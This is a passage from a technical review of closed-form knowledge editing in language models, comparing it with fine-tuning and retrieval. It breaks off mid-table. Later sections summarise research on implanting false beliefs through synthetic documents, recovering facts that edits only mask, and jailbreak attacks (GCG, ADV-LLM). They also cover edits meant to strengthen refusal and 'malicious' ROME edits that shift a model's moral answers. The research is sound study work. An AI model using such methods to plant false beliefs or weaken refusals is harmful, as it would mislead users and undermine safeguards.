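Liu and colleagues predict that the edit will fail when $D$ is larger than the tolerance radius $R$. $R$ is the amount of random noise that can be added to the target value before accuracy on the original statements drops below a threshold, such as 90%. In Qwen2.5, $D$ was slightly larger than $R$ for subjects with several edits, but $R$ was about four times as large as $D$ for isolated edits.

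The radius shrinks because the edited facts share a key, so they must also share a value. MEMIT-Merge, the method under study, searches for one vector that makes every new answer likely. Each fact has a region of acceptable vectors, and the shared value must lie where these regions overlap. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients for different facts were almost perpendicular, and they attribute the small overlap to this. However, when gradients are perpendicular, a small step towards one answer neither helps nor harms another. If the answers conflicted, the gradients would point in opposite directions. The measurement of the smaller radius is solid, but the cause of the shrinkage is less clear.

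The covariance $C$ enters through the deviation. For one subject with a single shared value, the update is $r a^\top$ and

$$D = \|r\|\,|a^\top\delta|, \qquad a = \frac{C^{-1}k}{1 + k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

In this formula, $C^{-1}$ makes the edit more sensitive to changes in the key along rarely used directions, an effect called the "covariance trap". Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix reduced the measured deviation by a third.

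The formal proof of the trap fails, though, because it assumes that $k^\top C^{-1}\delta$ is close to zero. The deviation for one subject is proportional to that product, so the assumption would make the deviation disappear. The comparison between $D$ and $R$ is also only approximate. The noise used to measure $R$ points in random directions, while the deviation for one subject lies entirely along $r$, and the model may be more or less sensitive to changes along $r$ than to random ones.

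The remedy, RoSE, addresses both quantities. It replaces $C$ with the identity matrix in MEMIT's formula, and it searches for the target value using several forms of each prompt, including questions. It averages the gradients across each fact's wordings before combining the facts. The next table shows results for subjects with several edited facts, on instructions that the search had not used.

| Method | Success rate, Qwen2.5 | Success rate, Llama 3.1 | Generality, Qwen2.5 | Generality, Llama 3.1 |
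|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 26.0% | 22.4% | 38.7% | 41.2% |
| MEMIT | 50.5% | 35.9% | 44.7% | 44.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 63.8% | 34.3% | 49.6% | 44.1% |
| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5% | 75.1% | 52.8% | 58.5% |
| RoSE | 86.7% | 87.3% | 63.8% | 66.9% |

Locality stayed within about a point of the unedited models' scores, so removing $C$ did little visible harm on this test. Both parts of the remedy contributed to the gains. The varied prompts probably help because the editor no longer fits the value to statements alone.

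RoSE did less well with facts about people taken from long conversations. Its answers scored 21.9% in Qwen2.5 and 24.5% in Llama 3.1 on a measure of word overlap with the right answer. These scores were poor, though better than MEMIT-Merge's 15.9% and 14.4%. RoSE also needs all the facts about a subject at the same time, so an editor cannot simply add another one later.

### Longer texts

A single value vector at one token can make a model say "Spain", but it is unlikely to make the model produce a whole proof or computer program. AnyEdit, a method from 2025, therefore divides a long text into segments. For each segment, it takes the key at the last token before the segment and searches for a value that makes the segment likely. MEMIT's formula then inserts all the key-value pairs together.

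AnyEdit cuts the text at fixed intervals, which can separate a number from the equation it belongs to. Tian, He and colleagues (2026), in *AnyEdit++*, place the cuts where the text surprises the model most. The surprise at token $y_t$ is

$$S(y_t) = -\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

which is large when the model gave the token a low probability. These points often coincide with the start of a new step or idea. The keys there also resemble one another less than keys at fixed intervals do, which reduces interference between segments.

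The table gives average scores over seven kinds of text, including mathematics, code, news and poetry. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the model's output shares with the reference text.

| Method | Llama 3.1-8B | Llama 2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 42.6 | 26.6 | 58.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 40.4 | 26.0 | 62.4 |
| AnyEdit | 72.6 | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| AnyEdit++ | 75.0 | 50.1 | 85.3 |

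Most of the improvement comes from simply dividing the text. Choosing better places to divide it adds two to eight points on average, with the largest gain on code in Llama 2, from 50.8 to 70.5. Tian and colleagues also tested a fine-tuning method, which scored above 99 on both models they tried.

However, these scores measure only recitation. A model could reproduce an edited proof word for word and be unable to apply it to another problem. The design makes this likely, because the key for each later segment comes from a token inside the text. That key appears reliably only after the model has written the preceding segment, so a question about the middle of the text may not activate the edit.

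### Whether the old fact is gone

When an edited model stops saying that the Burj Khalifa is in the United Arab Emirates, the old fact may still be in its weights. The formula only adds a term, $\Delta W$, to the weight matrix, so anyone who kept a copy of $\Delta W$ could subtract it and get the original model back exactly.

*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that much of this is possible without such a copy. Its method needs only the edited model and a list of the facts to restore. Edits tend to dominate the strongest singular directions of the edited matrix, so weakening selected entries in those directions can undo the edits. The researchers made 100 edits, reversed 50 of them, and checked how often the model's next token then matched the original model's. The table shows the results for CounterFact.

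| Editing method | GPT-2 XL, edited | GPT-2 XL, reversed | Llama 3, edited | Llama 3, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 21% | 96% | 28% | 76% |
| MEMIT | 47% | 82% | 21% | 59% |
| AlphaEdit | 33% | 84% | 26% | 50% |

Across all methods, both datasets and the three models in the main experiments, agreement after reversal ranged from 41% to 98%. The edits meant to stay mostly survived, though less well in Llama 3 when the editing method had spread the change over several layers. Reversal also worked on the original editing prompts, although the researchers had used only rewordings to find the entries to weaken. The edits had therefore masked many of the old answers without erasing them. The answers that reversal didn't recover may also remain, since a better way of separating the edit from the original weights might recover them.

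Jiang and colleagues also forced edited models to begin their answers with the original model's first token, then let them continue. Between 37% and 57% of the following tokens matched the original continuation. This is weaker evidence that the old fact remains, because the first token often reveals the old answer. Any competent model that has just written "Swedish" in answer to a question about a language can go on to call it North Germanic.

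Masking may be enough to correct an outdated fact, but it is not enough to remove private or dangerous information, because someone with access to the weights may be able to recover it.

Later training could also weaken an edit unintentionally, because the least-squares calculation treats the rest of the network as fixed. If fine-tuning changes the earlier layers, "Burj Khalifa" will produce a different key, and the edit will deliver more or less than the intended change. If fine-tuning changes the later layers, the same value may no longer lead to "Spain". Anyone who fine-tunes a model after editing it therefore needs to test the edits again.

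## How closed-form edits compare with fine-tuning and retrieval

Some of the failures described so far may have little to do with least squares. A model that can't answer two-step questions without writing out the steps will miss many of them no matter how it receives a new fact. Researchers have to run the same tests on other methods to find out which failures are specific to closed-form edits.

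### Eleven methods on one test

Ren and colleagues, who also proposed the theory of distortion in weak directions, compared five closed-form methods (ROME, MEMIT, PMET, RECT and AlphaEdit) with two kinds of fine-tuning (FT-L and AdaLoRA). They also tested WISE, GRACE, a retrieval method called SCR, and MEND, which trains a second network to predict weight changes.

The edited models included Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. All the models answered in free-form text, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference.

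SCR outperformed AlphaEdit and the other methods that change weights after the full series of ZsRE edits to Llama 3.1. AlphaEdit had a success rate of 69.5% and a generality of 55.5%, but a locality of only 8.4% and a portability of 8.6%. Most of the other weight-changing methods, including ROME and MEND, fell to nearly zero on every measure.

The locality score looks worse than it is. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) reports 74% for AlphaEdit in the same model after 1,000 ZsRE edits. The results for the reasoning model include those of the unedited model, so they suggest why the two figures differ so much.

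| Method | Average, single edits | Success rate, sequence | Generality, sequence | Locality, sequence | Portability, sequence | Average, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 6.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| ROME | 24.7% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 22.3% | 46.0% | 35.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% | 24.2% |
| AdaLoRA | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRACE | 13.4% | 38.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.0% | 15.1% |
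| SCR | 56.6% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 15.5% | 45.3% | 60.2% |

The unedited model scores 15.5% on locality rather than 100%, so the judge probably compared answers with the dataset's, as some of the earlier tests did. AlphaEdit therefore lost about half of that 15.5%. The low baseline also limits the averages, so an editor that scored perfectly on the other three measures and changed no unrelated answers would average only about 79%.

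AlphaEdit's average was just as low after single edits, so accumulated damage doesn't explain it. Ren and colleagues' case studies suggest that the failure arises during reasoning. The edited model could produce the right next token and then return to the old fact as it reasoned. Sometimes it generated a plausible explanation that kept its reasoning coherent, or strayed from the question. A long chain of reasoning gives the model many ways to retrieve the old fact without using the edited key.

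Ren and colleagues conclude that methods which change weights consistently damage a model's core abilities, and their mathematics results support this for most of the methods, but not for AlphaEdit. After 10 edits, average accuracy had fallen by 2.7 points with ROME and 8.4 with RECT, and after 100 edits both were close to zero. AlphaEdit kept accuracy close to the original model's after 100 edits and sometimes slightly improved it. In this test, the model edited with AlphaEdit could still reason but made little use of the new facts.

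AlphaEdit did much worse on events, in which several people and attributes change at once, than on single facts. SCR again did best in nearly all settings, probably because a description of an event fits in a prompt as easily as a single fact.

### The part of the gap that editing explains

Retrieval is a good comparison for portability because it shows how well a model can use a fact given in its prompt. SCR scored 45.3%, so the reasoning model still missed more than half of the consequences. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged, so weight damage can't have caused those misses, although failed retrieval may have caused some.

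Singh found a similar pattern on RippleEdits, using the same 100 edits for every method.

| Method | GPT-J | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| ROME | 13.1% | 14.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 14.1% | 16.8% |
| New fact retrieved into the prompt | 39.6% | 43.8% |

Models with the fact in their prompt also failed most of these ripple-effect tests, so any method would do fairly badly on them with models of this size. But closed-form edits do far worse than these models can. In Qwen2.5, the edits hardly changed the score, while retrieval nearly tripled it.

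### Fine-tuning with ordinary settings

*Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (Gangadhar and Stratos, 2024) found that fine-tuning matched or beat specialised editors on large batches after small changes, such as training only on the words of the new answer. In Ren and colleagues' tests of the reasoning model, however, the fine-tuning method FT-L succeeded on 2% of single edits, less than the 3% that the unedited model got right. Papers on closed-form editing had reported similar failures of fine-tuning for years.

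Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, explain much of fine-tuning's earlier failure. Editing researchers had trained the model on one fact until it learned it, then moved on to the next without returning to earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole collection several times. Yang and colleagues compared the two schedules by using the fine-tuning method FT-M to put 1,000 ZsRE facts into Llama 3. After training on one fact at a time, the final success rate was 51% for the first fifth of the facts and 96% for the last fifth, because later facts had overwritten earlier ones. With repeated passes, it was at least 97% for every fifth.

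The schedule made an even larger difference to AdaLoRA, whose success rate on the same task rose from 3.8% to 90.5%. FT-L stayed near zero because it trains only on the last token of the answer. Ren and colleagues' results for these two methods are therefore probably weak evidence about fine-tuning itself.

Yang and colleagues made two further changes that protected general ability. They updated the weights on several facts at a time, which makes each update less erratic, and they searched for the best part of the model to train. In Llama 3 they tried 160 combinations of layer and module, and almost all gave near-perfect success. This is more evidence that a successful edit does not show where a model stores a fact. They chose $W_{\text{out}}$ in layer 22, which is the same kind of matrix that closed-form methods change, but much deeper in the network.

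They called the resulting method LocFT-BF and compared it with other editors on 3,000 facts from each of three collections, including WikiBigEdit, which Thede and colleagues published in 2025 to test lifelong editing. The models again generated text freely. The table shows the results for Llama 3, which averaged 57.3% on five general benchmarks before editing.

| Facts | Method | Success rate | Generality | General benchmarks | Seconds per edit |
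|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7% | 9.9 |
| ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7% | 12.3 |
| ZsRE | LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0% | 0.3 |
| CounterFact | MEMIT | 71.9% | 48.5% | 19.3% | 9.3 |
| CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 94.3% | 39.9% | 54.1% | 10.6 |
| CounterFact | LocFT-BF | 99.7% | 33.2% | 57.1% | 0.4 |
| WikiBigEdit | MEMIT | 10.8% | 10.8% | 23.6% | 10.4 |
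| WikiBigEdit | AlphaEdit | 64.7% | 51.2% | 54.1% | 14.2 |
| WikiBigEdit | LocFT-BF | 98.9% | 73.8% | 56.9% | 0.5 |

The closed-form methods were ahead only on generality for CounterFact. CounterFact's rewordings put irrelevant text before the prompt, and MEMIT and AlphaEdit already use random prefixes when they search for a target value. LocFT-BF scored higher than both once Yang and colleagues added similar prefixes to its training data.

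LocFT-BF also worked at a scale few closed-form experiments have approached. After 100,000 ZsRE edits to Qwen2.5-72B, the success rate was 99.8% and generality was 57.6%, while the model's average score on general benchmarks fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%.

These results are strong, but the comparison favours fine-tuning in some respects. LocFT-BF trains repeatedly on all the facts together, so it is closer to a batch method than to a sequential one. Adding a new fact means retraining on the whole collection. A fairer comparison would be with MEMIT, run in one large batch or with batch-equivalent updates.

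Some of AlphaEdit's other scores in this comparison are also suspiciously low. In Qwen2.5, its success rate after 3,000 ZsRE edits was 2.7%. Fang, Xie and Ran report 99% success after 1,000 edits in the same model, with 88% for both generality and locality. The larger number of edits and stricter scoring might explain part of this difference, but poor settings seem at least as likely a cause. Ren and colleagues found AlphaEdit sensitive to its settings and to the model's design.

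Yang and colleagues did not measure locality in their comparison. They therefore left out WikiBigEdit's locality questions, which share subjects and relations with the edited facts and which Fang, Xie and Ran consider the reason it is harder than ZsRE. General benchmarks are not a substitute, because closed-form edits could damage many neighbouring facts without lowering the benchmark scores much. The same may be true of LocFT-BF.

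### Whether the model keeps to the new fact

A model may repeat a new fact when asked but drop it as soon as someone objects. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* by putting 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Nine were absurd, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity. Five were technical claims that sound plausible, for example that small children dream in black and white. The other ten were invented versions of recent events, half of them from after the model's training data ended.

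Each fact came with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. The researchers then compared three ways of giving it to the model:

- For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers kept the one that worked best.
- For closed-form editing, they split the description into single-sentence claims and inserted them with AlphaEdit.
- For synthetic document fine-tuning, they generated 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the fact for granted, and trained the model on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

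They use "belief depth" for how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in training. Their first group of tests measured whether the model used the fact in tasks that never mentioned it. One false fact was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model had to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompted and fine-tuned models generally applied false facts in such tasks unless the facts were absurd, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly didn't.

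The second group of tests put the model under pressure. In one, the researchers told it that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. In others, it had to find the error in a text based on the implanted fact, or defend its answer over four turns against a model that argued the opposite.

Kansas voters rejected an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022, but one implanted fact was that they had approved it. When told to answer from common sense, the fine-tuned model still said that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model corrected the claim. The model edited with AlphaEdit also gave the true result, with no sign that it had been given a false one.

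Fine-tuned facts mostly survived these challenges, and extra reasoning hardly weakened them. In a smaller experiment with the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, the model switched its answer partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Absurd facts held up less well. A model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

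For the third group, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. Both prompting and fine-tuning usually led a standard probe to classify the implanted fact as true and the original as false. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model that had received 20 false and 20 true facts, still identified most of the false ones. It missed only fine-tuned facts about recent events, including all of those from after the end of the training data and three of the five from before it.

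Prompting and retrieval both put the fact in the model's input, so these results qualify SCR's lead. A model may use a retrieved fact correctly in Ren and colleagues' tests and still abandon it when challenged. However, every fact that Slocum and colleagues tested for robustness was false, and the challenges pushed the model back towards the truth. A correct update with its source in the prompt would probably withstand such challenges better.

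### How fair the test was to AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit needs a short subject and a short object. Inserting a story several paragraphs long into a 70-billion-weight model is far from the setting AlphaEdit was designed for. Slocum and colleagues describe the difficulty with a claim such as "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%", which doesn't specify the amendment. If the editor adds the missing context, the vector at the subject's last token, which serves as the key, carries that context too and no longer represents the subject alone.

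Giving AlphaEdit many rewordings of each claim brought no consistent improvement, so a shortage of examples doesn't fully explain the result. According to the paper's description of the method, the edit changed the up-projection, $W_{\text{in}}$, in a single layer, whereas AlphaEdit normally changes $W_{\text{out}}$ in several. If that description is accurate, a standard AlphaEdit edit might have done better. The result still agrees with the weak portability that other groups have measured.

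The small size of a closed-form edit is probably not the main obstacle. Slocum and colleagues also fine-tuned the model with a rank-one change to each trained matrix, the same rank as a ROME edit. One pass over the 40,000 documents worked poorly, but ten passes implanted the facts well. The variety of the documents mattered more. A model trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but used the fact much less in related tasks. Shallow learning is therefore a risk for any method that works from a few similar sentences, as closed-form editors nearly always do.

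Fine-tuning shares other faults with closed-form editing. Closed-form editors insert a denial almost as if it were an assertion, and fine-tuning does something similar. When every training document opened with a warning that its content was false, the model still absorbed all but the absurd claims. Fine-tuned models also bring up new facts where they don't belong. One had learned a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval, and it mentioned the drug when asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data and starting each document with a special tag made this much rarer.

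Fine-tuning on documents also doesn't reliably change what a model does. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis changed the sentiment of a model's answers to direct questions, but not its behaviour in later tasks. Training on political conversations did affect behaviour in such tasks. This limit matters for any attempt to change a model's values by changing its facts, whatever the method.

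### Deciding when a stored fact applies

Retrieval and other external stores avoid damaging the model's weights, but the system has to decide for every prompt whether a stored fact is relevant. In Fang, Xie and Ran's tests on Llama 3.1, GRACE had a success rate of 99% and a locality of 100% after 1,000 edits, but a generality of only 5%, because its matching was too strict for most rewordings to trigger the stored edit.

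HoReN, their own method, also leaves the original weights unchanged and stores a key and a value for each edit beside one layer. It compares keys by angle, not length. Before looking for a match, it moves the prompt's vector a small step towards the stored keys it most resembles, which helps rewordings find the right edit. HoReN takes only one step because repeating it until the vector settled would also pull unrelated prompts towards stored edits. Methods that leave the weights unchanged therefore also face a trade-off between generality and locality, but the designer can adjust it directly.

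With this change, the overall score, a geometric mean of success, generality and locality, stayed above 0.93 through 50,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3.1. AlphaEdit's score fell from 0.82 after 2,000 edits to 0.08 after 10,000 because of how it updates the weights.

Benchmarks may make external stores look better than they are. Singh built a memory called INLAY, which favours the stored answer's tokens when a prompt matches, and ran it on 1,689 questions from three collections. He tried every action the system could take on each question: repeating the stored answer, reasoning from retrieved text, or ignoring the memory. Ignoring the memory was never the only action that worked, because all the questions asked about edited facts. A system that always applied its memory would therefore score no worse on these tests than one that could ignore it. In ordinary use, most questions are unrelated to any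 edit, and a false match would replace a correct answer with an irrelevant one.

### Time, running costs and memory

Closed-form edits are not especially quick to make, mainly because searching for the target value takes time. The following table compares the measured resource use of each method. The measurements come from different models and hardware, so only the large differences are informative.

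| Method | Cost of adding a fact | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, AlphaEdit | 9–14 seconds | None |
| LocFT-BF, 3,000 facts together | 0.2–1 second per fact | None |
| Synthetic documents | About $16–80 to generate the text, plus training | None if the adapter is merged into the weights |
| INLAY | 5–15 milliseconds | Searching the store |
| SCR | Storing the fact | Searching the store and reading a longer prompt |

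Average times can mislead, because the best method depends on whether the facts arrive together or one at a time. At the rates measured on ZsRE, 3,000 edits to Llama 3 would take AlphaEdit about ten hours and LocFT-BF less than 14 minutes. But if one more fact arrived the next day, AlphaEdit could add it in about 12 seconds, while LocFT-BF would have to train on the whole collection again. Someone maintaining the model could avoid most of this retraining by saving up new facts and training once a week.

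Retrieval, by contrast, adds a fact almost instantly but slows every later answer. For a model that answers millions of questions a day, that delay could easily outweigh the few seconds saved on each edit. Ren and colleagues found no method that was fast at both editing and answering.

Closed-form edits don't make the model larger, but computing them requires extra memory. For Llama 3, each key covariance matrix has 14,336 rows and columns and takes up about 0.8 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Editing five layers requires five of these matrices. Yang and colleagues' claim that this is practically infeasible for much larger models seems too strong, since Fang, Xie and Ran ran AlphaEdit on a model with 32 billion weights, where it kept a success rate of 97% after 1,000 edits, and Slocum and colleagues ran it on one with 70 billion.

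A rank-one edit to one of Llama 3's $W_{\text{out}}$ matrices can be stored as two vectors totalling 18,432 numbers, or about 74 kilobytes. Anyone who has these vectors can undo the edit or calculate how strongly it acts on a given key. The same would be true of a rank-one fine-tuned adapter, but a ROME edit is easier to interpret because one vector comes from the subject's name and the other from the new answer. This advantage fades over a long sequence of edits, since later edits depend on the weights left by earlier ones. With an external store, a fact can be removed by deleting its entry, whatever was added later.

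A closed-form edit also needs little data, only a sentence or two for each fact and a sample of ordinary text that serves for all of them. Because the change is in the weights, it works without a search system or control over the prompt, so a developer can publish the corrected model for others to run. Fine-tuning has the same advantage and has so far scaled better. On present evidence, retrieval is safer for frequent updates to a model that the developer hosts. Closed-form edits make most sense for a few urgent corrections with short answers, where the developer can test the neighbouring facts by hand.

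## Using fact-editing methods on judgments and behaviour

Closed-form edits suit facts, which have a named subject and a short answer. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, tell the truth or keep promises has neither. Researchers have still applied ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit to such dispositions, usually by phrasing them as facts. The edits often change the model's answer to the edited question, but whether they change the underlying disposition is much less clear.

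### Finding a key for a disposition

An edit that strengthens refusal would need a key that appears with every dangerous request and no harmless one. The only tokens certain to appear in every dangerous request are the formatting markers that chat software puts around a user's message, and harmless requests have those too. An editor could still take the key from the closing marker, but only if the key there differs reliably between dangerous and harmless requests.

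The target value is also harder to define, because making the right first words likely is not enough. For example, a model can begin with "I can't help with that" and then give the instructions anyway.

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) avoids these difficulties by editing judgments about particular actions. Its dataset contains more than 1,200 edits, each with an action, a verb and a judgment. One edit replaces "accountability" with "self-incrimination" in "Confessing to a mistake demonstrates accountability". ROME takes its key from the last token of the action phrase, here "mistake". The vector at that token carries information about the earlier words, so confessing to a mistake and making one can produce different keys. But the paraphrase "owning up to an error" also produces a different key.

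Some of these edits would barely affect a model's values even if they generalised perfectly. One replaces "biodiversity" with "tourism" as what funding wildlife conservation protects, but a model could believe it protects both without changing its view of conservation. The dataset's structure is more promising; for each of four ethical theories, GPT-4 listed 30 broad actions, such as keeping promises, and ten specific cases of each. If an edit to a broad action carried over to its specific cases, that would look more like a change of disposition than a memorised phrase.

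Fact-editing methods struggle with this step from the general to the specific even when no morality is involved. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used ROME to change the definitions of concepts in Llama 2. The success rate was 49% after 20 edits, 28% after 100 and 10% after 200, a faster decline than with facts. A separate score measured whether examples of a concept followed its new definition. It was only 25 after 20 edits and 10 after 100, so the model mostly kept the old examples under the new definition. PRUNE, the method introduced in the paper, raised the success rate after 200 edits to 36%. The coding error in early versions of ROME may have sped up the collapse, but it would presumably have affected the factual edits too.

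One remedy is to insert examples along with the concept. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *CONKE* for commonsense knowledge, which they consider a poor fit for strict triples. They used GPT-4o to turn each triple into a more general one and then write new examples of it, producing about 160,000 triples. An automatic checker rated commonsense statements from MEMIT-edited models as more plausible when the edits included these additions. This method widens coverage only by listing more situations.

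### How much room the null space leaves

Suppose an editor collects keys from dangerous requests and uses AlphaEdit to add the same residual $r$, which promotes refusal, to the value for each one. The preserved keys come from harmless requests. For a single key $k$, AlphaEdit's formula reduces to

$$\Delta W\,k = \frac{s}{1+s}\,r, \qquad s = k^\top P k = \|Pk\|^2.$$

Here $s$ is the squared length of the key's component in the permitted directions. Dangerous and harmless requests have a lot in common, such as grammar, topics and the form of a question. If their keys lie mostly in the same directions, the projection removes most of $k$ and leaves a small $s$. For example, if $k = (1,\,0.1)$ and only the second axis is permitted, $s$ is 0.01 and the edit produces about 1% of the intended change.

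More examples can help when their keys have the same permitted component. With $n$ such keys, the share rises to $ns/(1+ns)$, so 100 would bring it to 50%. But if the permitted components are perpendicular to one another, each key still receives only 1%, and a new dangerous request could receive nothing if its component points in yet another direction.

Even in the favourable case, the edit could push some harmless requests towards refusal. To deliver 50% of the change through a component of 0.1, it needs the input direction $(0,\,5)$. A harmless request outside the sample would be pushed just as strongly if its key also had a component of 0.1 along the same axis.

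A null-space edit requires harmless prompts to score almost exactly zero along the direction it acts on, so being able to classify prompts accurately doesn't guarantee that there is room for such an edit. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that a linear classifier separates harmful from harmless prompts with high accuracy across a model's layers, but a classifier needs only a threshold between the two groups. If harmful prompts score 3 along some direction and harmless ones score 2, a threshold of 2.5 separates them perfectly. A weight edit acts in proportion to the score, so along this direction harmless prompts would receive two-thirds as much of the change as harmful ones.

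Dispositions can also overlap in the output. The projection does not prevent this, because it limits which keys trigger the edit but not what $r$ does afterwards. *Steering Externalities* tested two benign steering vectors, one that made a model more compliant and one that made it answer in the JSON data format. At layer 30, they moved 60.8% and 58.2% of harmful prompts, respectively, to the harmless side of the classifier's boundary. If $w$ is the classifier's direction, adding a steering vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ changes the score by $\alpha\,w^\top v$, which is zero only when the two are perpendicular. The residual of a weight edit could overlap with $w$ in the same way, so an edit for one disposition may weaken another wherever it takes effect.

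These arguments show only that the room may be small. *AlphaSteer* (2025) applies a null-space constraint to changes in activations instead of weights. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, its changes left the activations for harmless prompts largely the same but moved those for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) far enough to make the model refuse. The amount of room probably depends on the layer and the sample of harmless requests. An editor could estimate it in advance by calculating $s$ for dangerous requests left out of the edit.

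### AlphaEdit applied to refusal and truthfulness

In an appendix to *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a null-space edit of this kind. They took the keys from harmful prompts and the target values from the block's outputs in refusals. They took the preserved keys from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and applied AlphaEdit's usual formula.

They measured refusal in Llama 2 under two jailbreak attacks on harmful requests. GCG uses gradients to search for the attacking text, while ADV-LLM uses a language model trained to write it. They also adapted the edit to truthfulness in Llama 3 and tested it on TruthfulQA, which measures how often the model ranks a true answer above a plausible false one, and on Expert-FACTOR, another test of false statements.

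| Model and test | Before | After AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, refusals under GCG | 70.0% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2, refusals under ADV-LLM | 29.8% | 30.9% |
| Llama 2, average refusals | 49.9% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Llama 3, Expert-FACTOR | 41.5% | 40.7% |

The edit had little effect. Average refusals rose by 0.4 points, neither truthfulness score improved, and scores on maths, programming and commonsense questions moved by only half a point in each model.

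Sun and colleagues conclude that null-space constraints are too restrictive for controlling behaviour. A small $s$ would explain the result, but they didn't test a version without the projection, so the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. They edited only one layer, a third of the way through the model, whereas AlphaEdit normally edits several. They also copied the target values from refusals instead of searching for values that cause refusal, so those values might have had no effect even if the matrix had returned them exactly. Adding the values directly to the block's output, as Li and colleagues did with the residuals for facts, would have shown whether they had an effect.

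The feed-forward block may also be the wrong place to edit. When Sun and colleagues restricted their own method to feed-forward neurons, refusals rose much less than when they restricted it to attention heads. They searched for the best settings for that method, an alternative to AlphaEdit that raised average refusals to 88.2%, but describe no such search for AlphaEdit. The results are good evidence that applying AlphaEdit directly to one layer fails, but weaker evidence against null-space editing of behaviour in general, especially given the results of *AlphaSteer*.

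### Moral scenarios as triples

*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most positive results. It introduces BehaviorBench, a set of 1,001 moral scenarios from ten existing datasets, and turns each scenario into a triple. In some triples, the subject is a situation and the object is what the model would do. In others, the subject is an action and the object is a moral judgment of it.

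In one situation, students discuss who did what in a group project. The good action is to share the credit, and the bad one is to exaggerate one's own part. GPT-4.1 summarized the situation as "discussing group project contributions" and wrote the question "How would you behave when discussing group project contributions?" The question had to contain the exact words of the summary so that ROME could treat the summary as the subject.

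On open models, Huang and colleagues tested ROME, the fine-tuning method FT-M, and editing through the prompt. ROME and FT-M were highly effective at producing the intended answer in the edited scenario, whether that answer was good or bad. Prompting was less consistent. On commercial models, where prompting was the only option, it worked much better for good behaviour than for bad. This was partly because prompting, unlike a weight edit, relies on instructions, and those models resisted unethical ones.

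Huang and colleagues then made a single edit and measured the model's "moral accuracy" on other scenarios, meaning how often its answers matched the datasets' labels. ROME and FT-M generally shifted this score more than prompting did. The score changed most on scenarios about justice and virtue, and least on those about duties. They interpret the results as a shift in the model's "global moral alignment".

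Some of the labels are debatable. In one scenario, which the dataset classes as highly ambiguous, a family asks a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak. The benchmark labels refusal as the good action. In such cases, moral accuracy measures agreement with one side of a dispute.

### Reading a wide shift after one edit

A wide shift could mean that the edit has changed something general about the model's moral outlook, as Huang and colleagues suggest, or that the edit has poor locality. Their definition of a successful edit requires the model's answers to stay the same on every input outside the edited scenario, so a change in unrelated scenarios counts as a failure, even if an editor who wanted to improve the model's ethics would welcome it.

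Alternatively, the edit may have made one answer more likely whatever the question. An edit that changes a judgment from "acceptable" to "wrong" adds a residual that promotes "wrong". If the keys for other actions resemble the edited key, the edit also adds this residual for those actions, and the model answers "wrong" more often for actions of every kind without having learned anything about ethics.

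The researchers balanced the labels, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50%. A bias towards one answer could therefore explain a fall to about 50%, but not far below it. It could also explain some improvements. If the unedited model condemns every bad action and half of the good ones, its accuracy is 75%. An edit that made it less likely to condemn any action could raise that score without making it better at telling good from bad.

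The researchers also edited in both directions and repeated the measurements five times. Testing both directions helps rule out general damage, which would be unlikely to raise accuracy after a benevolent edit. But they describe neither of the controls that would best separate the remaining explanations. One is a neutral edit of the same size, such as changing where the model places a landmark. The other is a change of answer format, such as swapping the labels A and B or asking whether an action is acceptable instead of wrong. With ROME, they could also have computed $a^\top q$ for each test prompt. If the shift were largest where this number was largest, leakage through similar keys would be the likely cause.

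Huang and colleagues checked for side effects in Llama 3 and found almost none. The scores after ROME are averages over five edits.

| Test | Before | After a malicious ROME edit | After a benevolent ROME edit |
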